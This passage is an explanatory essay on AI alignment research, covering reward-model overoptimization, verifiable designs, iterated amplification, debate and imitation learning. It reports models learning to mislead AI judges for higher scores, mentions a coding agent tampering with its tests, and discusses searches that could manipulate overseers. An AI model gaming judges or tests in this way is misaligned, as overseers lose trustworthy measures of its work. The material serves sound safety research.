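To test how search affects a judge's reliability, experimenters need to know the true quality of the answers the judge approved, and collecting enough human opinions is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" model in place of human raters. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and labelled which answer it scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller judges, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then searched for answers that the small judges rated highly and scored those answers with the gold model.

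The simplest search generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Its distance from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n nats, and d stands for the square root of this distance. The gain in the gold model's score followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the judge. The gain rises, peaks and then falls. By this formula it returns to zero at four times the distance at which it peaked, so if choosing the best of 100 answers gave the best results, choosing the best of about five million would be no better than not choosing at all. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

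Simple random noise cannot explain the fall. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then really about 2 points above average. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but more searching still helps. A real decline means either that the noise did not follow this pattern, for example because a few answers got wildly inflated scores, or that the judge was systematically wrong about the kinds of answers that the search found.

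Larger judges and more data both helped, although judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training with a penalty for moving away from the original model gave no measurable improvement over stopping early. This fits the doubts Cohen and colleagues raised about such penalties.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons the judge learned from and K is how far the search may move from the original model. They trained judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and the formula accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain each judge allowed. It held even when about a third of the labels were wrong.

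If the gain followed this formula exactly, 500 times as much data would increase it by only about 40%. Doubling the gain would require raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, from 600 to about 130 billion. The gain grows slowly partly because the best of a large pool is usually only slightly better than the best of a smaller one, which would limit even a perfect judge. But under the formula, search beyond about log M also brings no further benefit, and it risks the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Collecting more human judgements is therefore a slow way to make heavy search safe.

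A judge that reasons before giving its verdict might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a gold model of 120 billion parameters. Some judges learned to give only the gold model's scores, while others also learned to reproduce its reasoning. On a fixed set of answers, both kinds agreed with the gold model about equally well. But models trained against the judges without reasoning got rising scores from those judges and eventually lower scores from the gold model. Models trained against the reasoning judges also got very high scores from the gold model.

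When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the models had learned a general formula for misleading the judges. They had already instructed the gold model to guard against answers written merely to score well. An 8-billion-parameter model that had trained against a reasoning judge half its size misled both the gold model and GPT-4.1, the usual judge in a popular public test. In that test, it won about 90% of its creative writing comparisons against an established Google model and ranked above several much stronger systems. This is evidence against the hope that a more intelligent overseer is enough, because a small model found a weakness in far larger ones without training against them directly. It also shows that a judge's agreement with people on ordinary designs would reveal little about whether it is safe to optimize designs against that judge.

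Brief training against an AI judge can still be useful. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), it raised a language model's scores on tests that didn't involve the judge, including 13.2 points on a programming test and 5.8 on graduate-level science questions. To limit drift, the developers used a version from only 20 steps into this training, although later versions got higher scores from the judge. They also tried rewarding the model for short reasoning, but it stopped reasoning altogether.

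A theorem by Marklund and colleagues fits this pattern. For any amount of information about what people want, however small, some objective carrying that much improves on an uninformed policy if it is optimised weakly enough, but strong optimisation of a fixed objective tends towards catastrophe. In practice, it is hard to know when to stop optimising. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the gold scores, and the developers of the language model had independent tests. People who ask a narrow imitator to judge whether a new kind of successor is safe would have neither gold scores nor independent tests of its safety.

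### Designs that people can check completely

The best reply on Chantiel's behalf is that some designs need no learned judge. Someone who wants one particular cube solved can ask for a list of moves instead of a program. Every entry must be one of 18 turns, so the list can't transmit phone signals, and a few lines of code can apply the turns and check whether the cube is solved. Restricting the designer's output this way leaves almost no room for a hidden Y, so even a completely untrusted designer could safely do this work.

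Parts of AI design resemble this, though they differ in how much a check can establish.

| Part of the design | What people can check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A faster version of a known calculation | That it gives the same results as the original, by proof or on a very large number of inputs | Very little, if the code can do nothing except return numbers |
| A proof that an algorithm has some property | Every step, with a proof-checking program | Whether that property is the one that matters |
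| The structure of a network and its training settings | Speed, memory use and accuracy on new data | How the trained network behaves in other situations |
| The training data and the objective | Simple features, such as duplicates and errors | What the successor will learn from them, including traits that no reader could see in the data |
| The decision to put a successor to use | Its behaviour in the tests that people thought of | Its behaviour when it has new opportunities |

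Proof is more practical than it may seem for some of this work. Christiano suggested that if a property is easy to satisfy and the task itself is hard, proving the property might add little to the resources needed for training. One such property is that a piece of code never writes outside its own memory. The tests also have to be out of the designer's reach, or the designer may do to them what the coding agent did to the simulator.

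The higher rows of the table cover work that takes researchers a lot of time, so narrow designers could be both safe and valuable there. But that work mostly makes AI systems faster or cheaper to train and doesn't determine what they will do. A perfectly verified training program will train a dangerous successor as efficiently as a safe one. If narrow designers took over only the work that people can check completely, more capable successors would arrive sooner, and people would have less time to decide whether to trust them.

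## Building a stronger system from short-lived imitators

A narrow imitator does not know enough to decide whether a successor will behave well. Iterated amplification tries to supply the missing knowledge by combining many imitators, so that the group can judge a design that no member could judge alone. Each imitator would work for only an hour or a day, because nobody could collect enough longer examples of human work to train on.

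The scheme only works if people can split hard thinking into short pieces, an idea known as factored cognition. They repeatedly divide a complex problem into sub-tasks that someone can complete without knowing the whole problem. *Solving math problems by relay*, an account of an experiment on the idea, explains that a sub-task from a hard physics problem should make sense to someone who doesn't know it is about physics. This is stricter than the division of labour in a company, where the person designing the brakes knows that the company is making a car.

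Christiano and colleagues argue that the assumption is realistic because organisations often outperform individuals, and copies of an AI assistant should be easier to coordinate than employees. The copies have no careers to protect, and one can wait until another has finished.

### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky kept asking Christiano what such a group would look like before training compressed it into a single model. Christiano described people who live for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers. None of them has any concept of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a person who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, and the room as a whole gives sensible replies in Chinese. Yudkowsky pointed out that if the room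 orders food from a restaurant, the person inside can't make it order the dishes they like.

Similarly, if kind people operate the parts of a computer by hand, their kindness does not affect what its program does. Letting them break the rules whenever they see fit would not help, because they can't tell whether a symbol serves a good purpose or a bad one. Yudkowsky concluded that an agent's good intentions apply only to what it understands. When a group understands something that its members do not, the group does not automatically inherit their good intentions about it.

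He then challenged Christiano to explain how short-lived workers could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks. Ordinary training uses the slope of the error, meaning how much the error changes when each parameter changes slightly. The Hessian is a table of how those slopes themselves change. For a network with a million parameters it has a trillion entries, which is too many to calculate. Hessian-free optimisation avoids writing out the table by comparing the slopes at two nearby points:

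Hessian × v ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] / ε

Here θ is the list of parameters, g gives the slopes, v is a direction in which to change the parameters, and ε is a small number. Calculating the slopes twice shows how they change along v, and repeating this for several directions gives a good training step.

Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation because it has no obvious everyday metaphor. People can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but he knew of nothing similar that would let someone use this method in a design without knowing calculus. The workers in his challenge are clever, but each knows only arithmetic in the morning, can learn algebra by the evening, and then disappears, so none reaches calculus. He could not see how they would invent the method except by carrying out, step by step, an AI program that none of them understood. Their good intentions would then have no influence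 on the program.

The group might instead search for whatever its members approve of, much as evolution searches for whatever survives. Yudkowsky expected a search much more intelligent than the workers to find ways of manipulating them. As he understood it, the realistic version of the scheme would start with agents less intelligent than an average person. He was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent the wheel, though he thought a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things.

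Christiano agreed that the scheme would then be "back to square one". As with inexact copies, his case for safety relied on combining agents in ways that add ability without adding harmful optimisation. Whether enough such ways exist depends on how far people can split thinking into smaller parts, which he saw as the real disagreement. He expected even people with very little time to eventually converge on good enough answers.

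A defender of factored cognition on LessWrong supported that expectation by arguing that a person who thinks about a problem for a hundred years also divides it into smaller problems, choosing each one in light of what came before. Someone at the top of a tree of short-lived workers does the same, so this cannot be what makes the long-lived thinker better. But the long-lived thinker learns calculus once and remembers it, while each new worker depends on what earlier workers managed to write down. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* also raises the possibility that a tree of people cannot reproduce flashes of insight. If AI design needs them, the method will not be capable enough, even if it is safe.

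Christiano proposed that he and Yudkowsky settle the matter by finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and testing them. Inventing an algorithm like Hessian-free optimisation was well beyond the machine learning of the time, but he thought researchers could test tasks that seemed even harder to him.

### Ten minutes at a time

Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors, suggested turning the idea into a programming game. His sample problem asks for the smallest cube whose digits have exactly five arrangements that are also cubes. He did not know how to solve it and expected to make little progress in ten minutes, but he was 75% confident he could solve it in five hours. A relay would split those five hours among thirty people, with ten minutes each.

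*Solving math problems by relay* describes a relay like this that ran from September to November 2018. Each player worked on a programming problem for ten minutes, then passed their code and notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The groups solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. That player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. But whoever left that job must have understood enough of the problem to know it would help.

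In at least one document, the players realised on their own that some turns should be used only to organise the notes. One of the organisers later said that the relay provided little evidence about factored cognition in general, since the difficulty could have come from the problems, the teams or the software.

The research organisation Ought (2020) studied the narrower question of whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Judges then rated single steps without seeing the review or the rest of the argument, and the group accepted a claim only if every step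 passed. The analysis used 2,722 judgements.

| What the judges rated | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Separate steps, with smaller claims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%. Ought also chose the cut-off for accepting a step separately for each row, after seeing the data. Two other settings gave accuracies of only 59% and 55%. The results are therefore weak evidence that splitting up an argument helps, and they do not show that the longer arguments worked better than the shorter ones.

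Under one setting, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they overlooked that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but other parts of the review suggested they were older, such as a mention that one was a college graduate. No short quotation could easily correct the impression. People checking an AI design one piece at a time could just as easily overlook a missing safeguard.

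### Models trained on pieces of a task

Two early experiments put trained models in the place of the workers. The toy problems of Christiano and colleagues included following a permutation, a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new position. The model had to say where an item would be after up to 63 moves. Whoever divided the question could look up only one move at a time, but could use the rule

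σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

where σᵏ(x) is the position of item x after k moves. To find the position after 32 moves, the coordinator asks an assistant for the position after 16, then asks for the position 16 moves after that. An assistant that has learned to answer for 16 moves therefore lets the team answer for 32, and the next assistant can learn this from the team. Training on the team's answers was at worst modestly slower than training on correct answers, and took about twice as much computation per question.

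The experiment shows that a model can learn several levels of a good division of labour, but a programmer who already knew how to solve each problem wrote the rules for dividing it. Yudkowsky's workers would have to discover such rules themselves, which the experiment did not test.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) took on a more natural task, summarising whole novels. They trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. A simple program cut the book into passages, the model summarised each one, and the program joined the summaries for the model to summarise again. If each summary is an eighth as long as its source, a novel of 100,000 words shrinks to 12,500 words, then about 1,600, then about 200.

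People judged each summary only against the text it directly summarised, so they did not need to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting example summaries of whole books without this help would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. Training on only the first 10 to 13 passages of each book, along with the summary that combined them, worked about as well as training on every level. This is encouraging for limited imitators, because the model learned from short pieces near the start of a book and could then summarise a whole one.

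Wu and colleagues asked people to read 40 popular books from 2020 and rate summaries of them from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5, but the model's average was well below that of human summaries. Many of its summaries read like lists of events. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man at a ball asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, reported a proposal of marriage. Wu and colleagues also worried about themes that build up gradually. If each sign of a growing resentment is too small to include in a chapter summary, the book summary will leave out the resentment entirely. A flaw that comes from many harmless-looking parts of an AI design could be missed in the same way.

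These experiments are several years old, and current models can read a whole novel at once. This task therefore no longer needs to be split, but that does not show what happens when a task is too large for any available model. *EnsemW2S* (2025) combines weak models without splitting the task. It trains them on problems that people can label, merges their predictions token by token, and uses the result to teach a stronger model, which improves on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Merging can reduce the errors of individual models, but each model still works on the whole question, so the method does not test whether a group of models can solve a problem that is too large for any one of them.

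### Mistakes that nobody can find

Splitting an argument into many steps can also hide a mistake. Debate, a method related to amplification, is meant to expose such mistakes by having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. On the podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes, who ran experiments on debate at OpenAI, gave the example of choosing a holiday. One system proposes a destination, and the other objects that the traveller's passport will not be ready. The first replies that paying for a faster passport costs less than flying to the alternative. The judge follows only one of many possible lines of argument. If an able opponent could have challenged any part of the argument, and the part it chose turns out to be sound, the judge has reason to trust the rest.

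Early on, Christiano favoured debate mainly because amplification might never train on the sub-question where an error is hidden, whereas an opponent in a debate could lead the judge to it. That only helps if the opponent can find the error. Researchers call an argument obfuscated if the opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but cannot find the faulty step.

Suppose a system claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. If a quick test shows that the number is not prime, then at least one of these claims must be false. But the test does not reveal which one, and finding a factor of such a number may be impossible in practice. The opponent can therefore determine that the argument is wrong but cannot win by pointing to the mistake.

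Well-meaning workers could produce an argument like this by accident. If it has 1,000 independent steps and each is 99.9% likely to be right, there is only a 37% chance that all of them are right, even though every worker would have good reason to approve the step they review.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution called prover-estimator debate. A prover divides a claim into smaller claims. An estimator gives a probability for each, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. They proved that an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent, provided that the argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities do not change the conclusion.

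The argument with 1,000 steps is not stable in this sense. If each step were 99.99% likely to be right instead of 99.9%, the chance that all were right would rise from 37% to 90%, but few people could tell whether a step was 99.9% or 99.99% likely to be right. The proof improves on earlier forms of debate, but nobody has shown that arguments for the safety of an AI design are usually stable.

### Copying the group or seeking its approval

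Even if a group gives good answers, the next model still has to learn from them. Christiano expected plain imitation to become inadequate for this step because a model would never have enough capacity to copy an amplified human exactly. A rough copy may fail at the task altogether, like the robot that knocked blocks over in its best attempt to imitate stacking them.

In approval-based amplification, the model instead proposes two answers, and a human helped by copies of the model chooses the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the chosen one. The model only needs to find answers that the group recognises as good, and no longer has to work the way the group would.

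Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on summaries of short passages. A model trained on 5,000 human-written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 human-written summaries. A model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one trained on 20,000 human-written summaries. Each comparison also took people about a third as long as writing a summary. Once the model had learned the basics by imitation, training it on approval was therefore a better use of people's time than more imitation.

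Christiano and Ought moved from imitation towards approval, although using approval brings back the danger of optimising against a judge. Christiano accepted this danger because he thought every version of the scheme needed an overseer that could recognise bad answers. If people can build such an overseer, they can also use it to provide the reward.

Hubinger argued for keeping imitation. He wanted a training objective for which any model with a perfect score would at least be trying to do what people want, because such an objective should be less likely to fail as models get better at optimising it. Perfect imitation would produce HCH, the endless tree of people, and whoever sets up the tree can choose and instruct those people. Training for approval instead would, at a perfect score, produce a tree in which people alternate with models that give whatever answers will please them. The people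 could write their own answers first and then rate how close the model's answers are, but Hubinger doubted this would be enough, because seeing the model's answer could change how they thought about the rating.

He also thought imitation could be competitive for building a first advanced AI whose main purpose is to help design a second one. That work requires language and reasoning more than physical skill, and imitation of human language can draw on general progress in language models.

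One critic replied that an objective based only on outputs cannot guarantee good intentions, because for any model with a perfect score, there is another that gives the same answers but first hacks the computer it runs on. Another critic pointed out that HCH is easy to make safe if it doesn't have to be useful, since everyone in it could be told to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Hubinger answered that he meant an HCH made up of actual people given careful instructions, which he thought was more likely to be too weak than unsafe.

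One such instruction would forbid the people in the tree to carry out arbitrary programs, which is how Yudkowsky expected them to lose control. This conflicts with a precaution in some designs, which let each worker see only a small amount of information because a misleading argument or a threat might corrupt one worker, who could then pass it on to the others. It is hard to see how workers with so little information could do complex tasks without running programs they do not understand. Hubinger therefore favoured letting them see more.

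Saunders, who worked on Ought's experiments, argued that without further limits, imitation carries the same kind of risk as approval. Nothing in the basic scheme stops a person in the tree from searching through every possible answer and giving the one that the assistants rate most highly. A model that imitated this person perfectly would then give the same answer as a model trained to maximise the assistants' ratings:

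best answer = the X that maximises the rating of "How good is X as an answer to Y?"

Here Y is the question. If a bad answer misleads the assistants into rating it highest, both models give that answer. The shortest-path problem of Christiano and colleagues included a search of this kind, in which the coordinator compared two possible next steps and kept the better one. That search was harmless because there were only two options and the problem had a correct answer.

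Wei Dai objected that if the group searches only a little because it is worried about safety, a faithful imitator should do the same. Saunders agreed that people could tell the group to limit its searches, but he thought defining a safe search that still let the system do difficult things might take a lot more work. He added that people can restrict approval, for example by allowing only answers that quote a text directly or by having a sceptical judge reject anything they do not understand.

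Saunders still expected imitation to be safer for problems that a group can solve without searching for approval, and wanted to use it wherever possible. He was more worried that many problems need such a search. One of his examples was finding better ways to split up problems than people already use, which an AI designing its successor would probably have to do.

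## What iterated amplification adds to plain imitation

Suppose that people can split most problems well enough for a group of short-lived imitators to solve them. Chantiel would still ask why anyone should build the group into the training procedure, since imitators of researchers could set it up themselves. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Researchers design more capable AI systems, and an imitator of researchers does what researchers do.
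2. Researchers can read about iterated amplification, so the imitator can too, and it can use the method if it judges it the best one available.
3. The method may not be the best. Researchers usually improve AI by inventing new algorithms, and the imitator could do that instead.
4. A bad self-modification is dangerous, but so is a bad distillation, so leaving the choice to the imitator is no more dangerous than making it in advance.
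5. Building in iterated amplification therefore adds nothing and removes the freedom to choose something better.

Chantiel imagined an imitator whose network had learned a messy way of finding routes. The imitator could write an efficient route-finding program, as any competent programmer could, and modify itself to use that program without waiting for further training to clean up the network.

### Where the argument holds

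The argument is sound for an upload, and also for a less exact imitator that can do everything a researcher does and keep at it for years. Such an imitator could read Christiano's proposal, try it on a small problem and drop it if the results were disappointing.

Christiano's replies to Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* strengthen the argument in these cases. He concedes there that amplification works no better than if you "let the human think for arbitrarily long". He doesn't consider this a strong objection, since he expects even short-lived workers to succeed eventually. But it means that amplification is a substitute for thinking time, and an upload that can run for as long as it likes doesn't need one.

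A limited imitator needs a built-in method because it can't do everything a researcher does. An imitator that copies one day of a researcher's work can read about iterated amplification in the morning and recommend it by the evening, but it can't run the training for three months, notice in the sixth week that the new assistant has become worse at spotting errors, and change course. A predictor of one kind of judgement can't even read the proposal. Someone else has to choose a method and keep it going, and building in iterated amplification means that people make this choice at the start. A limited imitator could not use the flexibility that Chantiel wanted to preserve.

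Chantiel's text-only imitator might avoid this problem when writing a mathematical proof, because the whole argument is on the page. It could then skip the months of work that a research paper condenses into a few pages. A paper about a new training method, however, reports measurements, which a system that only writes text would have to guess. To measure anything, it would have to choose experiments, repair the ones that failed and decide when to give up, which is the long work that papers mostly leave out.

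### A million fast copies

In 2025, Wyeth proposed a relative of iterated amplification and faced a similar question. In his protocol, a person takes advice from a slightly more intelligent AI, under rules that should prevent the advice from harming her by her own standards. A new system then learns to imitate the person working with her adviser, and the cycle repeats. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked why anyone would need the cycle. If training can produce a good imitation of some adult, say Joe, people could run a million copies of Joe at a hundred times human speed, which would supply 100 million years of his work on AI safety every year.

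Wyeth gave three reasons for wanting more than plain imitation. First, a copy at that speed would live through 1,000 years in a decade, and since nobody has lived that long, it isn't clear what a faithful imitation would do. Second, he expected that running the copies for shorter periods on many problems at once, which avoids the first problem, would be much less capable than other, easier ways of building AI. Third, he wanted a plan for eventually going qualitatively beyond human ability.

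One reader of Yudkowsky's critique had questioned whether that last aim is necessary, thinking that an imitation of Christiano whose moral reasoning was no better than his might be enough for a good outcome. Another reader agreed that this would be fine if nobody else were building systems that reason more powerfully. Otherwise, they said, the hard part is understanding whether people still have adequate control of the situation, rather than moral reasoning, and the outcomes of more powerful systems could look excellent to someone of Christiano's ability even if they weren't.

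Byrnes doubted that training could produce the copies of Joe. He thought imitation could capture what a person knows at one time, but not how that person works out new things over weeks and months. Language models trained purely by imitation are strong in areas that people already understand. They can use new information in their current text, but they don't update their own parameters when they discover something, and Byrnes considered the text a poor substitute for such updates. If he is right, even one round of distillation by imitation would lose most of the ability that matters for research.

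Byrnes proposed a test using AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. Someone trains AlphaZero to a chess rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and stops. An ordinary network learns to imitate the full record of its progress from beginner to 2500. That network then runs with its parameters fixed, to see whether it keeps improving to 3500, far above any human player. Byrnes felt sure that it would not, and Wyeth at first agreed. Byrnes then asked why an imitator of scientists should be able to continue the progress of science if an imitator of AlphaZero could not continue AlphaZero's. Wyeth replied that he had not realised the question was about future methods. He thought a future imitator could do it if it had the same access to the game and played about as many games.

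Branwen had described how a language model might do this for Go. The model writes out a position with an estimate of how good each move is. It imagines its 14 most promising moves and the 14 best replies to each, corrects the estimates, and trains on the corrected version. This is amplification followed by distillation, so a model that started doing it unprompted would behave as Chantiel expected imitators to. The training also changes the model's parameters, which Byrnes's test forbids. Byrnes had little objection to the method, since his point was that something has to update the parameters as the system works.

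An imitator that cannot learn is too weak to replace Joe, but adding such a learning process removes the reason for trusting it, which is that it was trained only to imitate human behaviour. If it then learns in some other way, its behaviour may change. Byrnes gave the example of a program that learns Pac-Man from people who were always kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps learning in order to raise its score, it will soon stop being kind to them.

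Wyeth wanted to avoid the choice by imitating Joe's way of learning too. Training would search a large family of learning procedures for the one whose behaviour matches Joe's. Byrnes accepted that this could work in principle. In practice, he thought the only way to find out what a learning procedure will do after millions of steps is to run it, and that people would then be running a learning algorithm and no longer imitating anyone. Wyeth saw no reason why imitation could not produce a system that runs a learning algorithm. Even if Wyeth is right, checking that the system learns as Joe does would require records of Joe learning over months, which are scarce.

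Iterated amplification partly avoids this dilemma. Each round updates the model's parameters once, so the next team can build on what the last one worked out. In the imitative version, each round also trains the model to match a team that includes a person, rather than to raise a score. The safety argument is weaker than for imitating Joe alone, since a team can do things that none of its members understands, but training still partly targets human behaviour. Byrnes's objection to distillation also matters less, because each assistant only has to reproduce what its team already worked out.

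### How far imitators can surpass people

Plain imitation is less limited than it sounds, because a model usually learns from many people. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) describes five ways such a model could outperform them. The model can average out their random errors, and answer each question as the specialists who usually write about it would. It can combine facts that no single person knows. It may find patterns in people's observations that they missed. It can also learn judgements that people make but cannot explain, and someone can then search for whatever those judgements favour. Such a search carries the risks of optimising against a judge.

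Combining facts is the most relevant of these for AI design. Suppose three training settings each add a fixed amount to a network's score when on and subtract the same amount when off. With all three on, the score is 8. One researcher switches off only the second setting, gets 4, and concludes that it is worth 2. Another switches off only the third, gets 6, and concludes that it is worth 1. A model that learns from both sets of notes can work out that the score will be 2 with the second and third settings off, which neither researcher could have known from their own results. This example is adapted from Cunningham's mathematical model, with invented numbers, and assumes that the settings don't affect one another, though real training settings often do.

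The model also depends on people writing about what they know. If both researchers filled their notes with guesses about every combination, Cunningham expects the imitator would learn an average of their beliefs and do worse than each researcher on the settings that researcher had tested. He found little clear evidence of imitators surpassing the best people, partly because many tests treat human answers as correct and so could not detect it.

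Chess has an independent measure of skill. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models received the moves as text and were never shown a board or the rules. Each model then played 300 games against the engine Stockfish to establish its rating.

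The result depended on how the models chose their moves. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each move with the probability it has learned, while at a temperature near 0 it almost always picks the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues' main result is that, at 0.001, the models that learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although elsewhere they give about 1450 for the 1000 model. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000. The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

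Suppose that in some position every player finds the right move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six blunders, each 10% of the time. An exact imitator also finds the right move only 40% of the time, while one that always picks the most common move finds it every time. Zhang and colleagues proved that lowering the temperature is necessary for an imitator to beat the best player in their idealised setting, where every player faces the same positions and contributes equally. This is because, at a temperature of 1, the imitator's average result equals the average of the players' results.

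In Zhang and colleagues' games, the lower temperature raised the chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, from 37.8% to 40.0% for an average position. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions where a blunder would have been costly. They think the model trained on players rated up to 1500 failed because those players' moves varied less. A player rated 1000 may play like a better player who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't simply play like a 2000 with more mistakes. If 60% of players fall into the same trap, a model that always picks the most common move will fall into it every time. Similarly, if researchers share a blind spot about AI safety, this kind of improvement would make a model that imitates them repeat it more consistently. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

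In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can also combine knowledge. They invented a large network of facts and simulated experts who each knew part of it. When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and were wrong about the rest in different ways, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. When the experts mostly wrote about their own specialities, the model could answer almost perfectly even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

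Questions that needed facts from two experts were much harder. For example, one expert might know which company someone works for, and another where the company has its headquarters. A model that could recall nearly all the single facts answered only 34% of such combined questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. More varied wording in the training text raised the model's score to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate fact before answering, it got over 60% right.

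Writing down the intermediate fact is a very small amplification, because it splits one question into two that the model can already answer. It needed no second round and no group, so plain imitation can gain some of the benefits of amplification if the model has room to write. It worked because the question was easy to divide and the necessary facts were already somewhere in the data. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills, which designing a more capable successor would probably require.

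### Making data that nobody recorded

Nesov's case for iterated amplification starts from the same shortage. He values it more as a way to influence what a model learns from than as a way to make the model more capable. To improve some aspect of an AI, people use the AI itself to produce a dataset that is better in that respect, then train a new version on it. Producing the dataset is the amplification step, and it lets people influence the data before training. Plain imitation has no such step, and more examples only bring the model closer to what its sources did.

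The experiment with invented facts shows how amplification might create training data that experts can't supply. The model's accuracy on combined questions rose steadily as it trained on more two-part questions, but the experts could write only a limited number because each knew only one area. The model's own written-out answers could provide more, including combinations no expert had produced, and training on them could teach it to answer in one step. But if only 60% of those answers were right, the new data would contain many mistakes, so someone would have to filter the answers or find a better procedure.

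Nesov also suggested that amplification could make the original data matter less. A model's training situations may differ from those where people will use it, but if repeated amplification pulls many different starting models towards the same result, they need not have been trained on the right examples. As a toy illustration, repeatedly averaging a number with 10 turns 2 into 6, 8 and then 9, and turns 30 into 20, 15 and then 12.5. After these three rounds, the gap has fallen from 28 to 3.5.

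The procedure would converge just as well if the 10 were the wrong number. Nesov acknowledged that people need a reason to think the result is useful, and that the idea of amplification does not provide one. In chess, the reason is that better models win more games. For a general-purpose AI, he thought that longer reflection and consultation with others might move models in a good direction, as long as the process did not exploit flaws in its own measure of success. Chantiel accepted that iteration might have this advantage but doubted that it outweighed the errors that repeated rounds add.

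### Go with and without a winner

AlphaGo's cycle of search and training works because every game has a winner, so a mistake introduced during the cycle makes the system lose games. Yudkowsky therefore argues that the system keeps pursuing wins because of the formal standard at the end of the search.

He contrasted this with an imaginary Go network that feeds its own results back into itself and chooses somewhat better moves the longer it runs. Naive amplification would train a second network to directly produce the state that the first reaches after 100 passes, run the original for another 200 passes from there, and train again on the result. No step in this process provides information about who would win. If the original network improved from a rating of 1500 to 1700 as it ran and then stopped improving, the later networks could reach 1700 sooner, but nothing in the process would raise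 their rating above that.

Yudkowsky concluded that without an outside standard, amplification works only if the thing it amplifies could become very intelligent on its own, given enough time. Christiano thinks people meet this condition. An imitation of people may not, because it might be unable to recognise when its earlier answers were wrong. Much also depends on whether its work can be split into parts.

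An outside standard can even make human examples unnecessary. Byrnes pointed out that if nobody had ever played Go, an imitator would have nothing to copy, while AlphaZero could learn the game as well as it does now. AI design has such standards for speed and accuracy, but none for whether a successor will still accept correction in untested conditions. On that question the group, like Yudkowsky's network, has only its own opinion to rely on. Repeated rounds could therefore make a group much better at building AI systems without improving its judgment of their safety as much.

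What amplification adds depends on what the imitator already has:

| Breadth | Working time | Data | Outside standard | What amplification adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything a researcher does | Years | Enough to imitate years of work | Not required | Nothing that the imitator could not arrange itself |
| Everything a researcher does in a day | One day | Many examples of a day's work, few longer ones | None | Possibly a great deal, if the group can split the work and recognise a good result |
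| Any subject people write about | One piece of text | Many people's writing, with different errors and specialities | None | Little where pooled knowledge is enough, more where a question takes several steps |
| One kind of question | One answer | Few or poor examples | A program can score the answers | A great deal on whatever the program scores, as in Go, with no assurance about anything else |
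| One kind of question | One answer | Few or poor examples | None | Mostly speed, unless a person who knows more takes part in every round |

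## Compounding errors and the case for a single round

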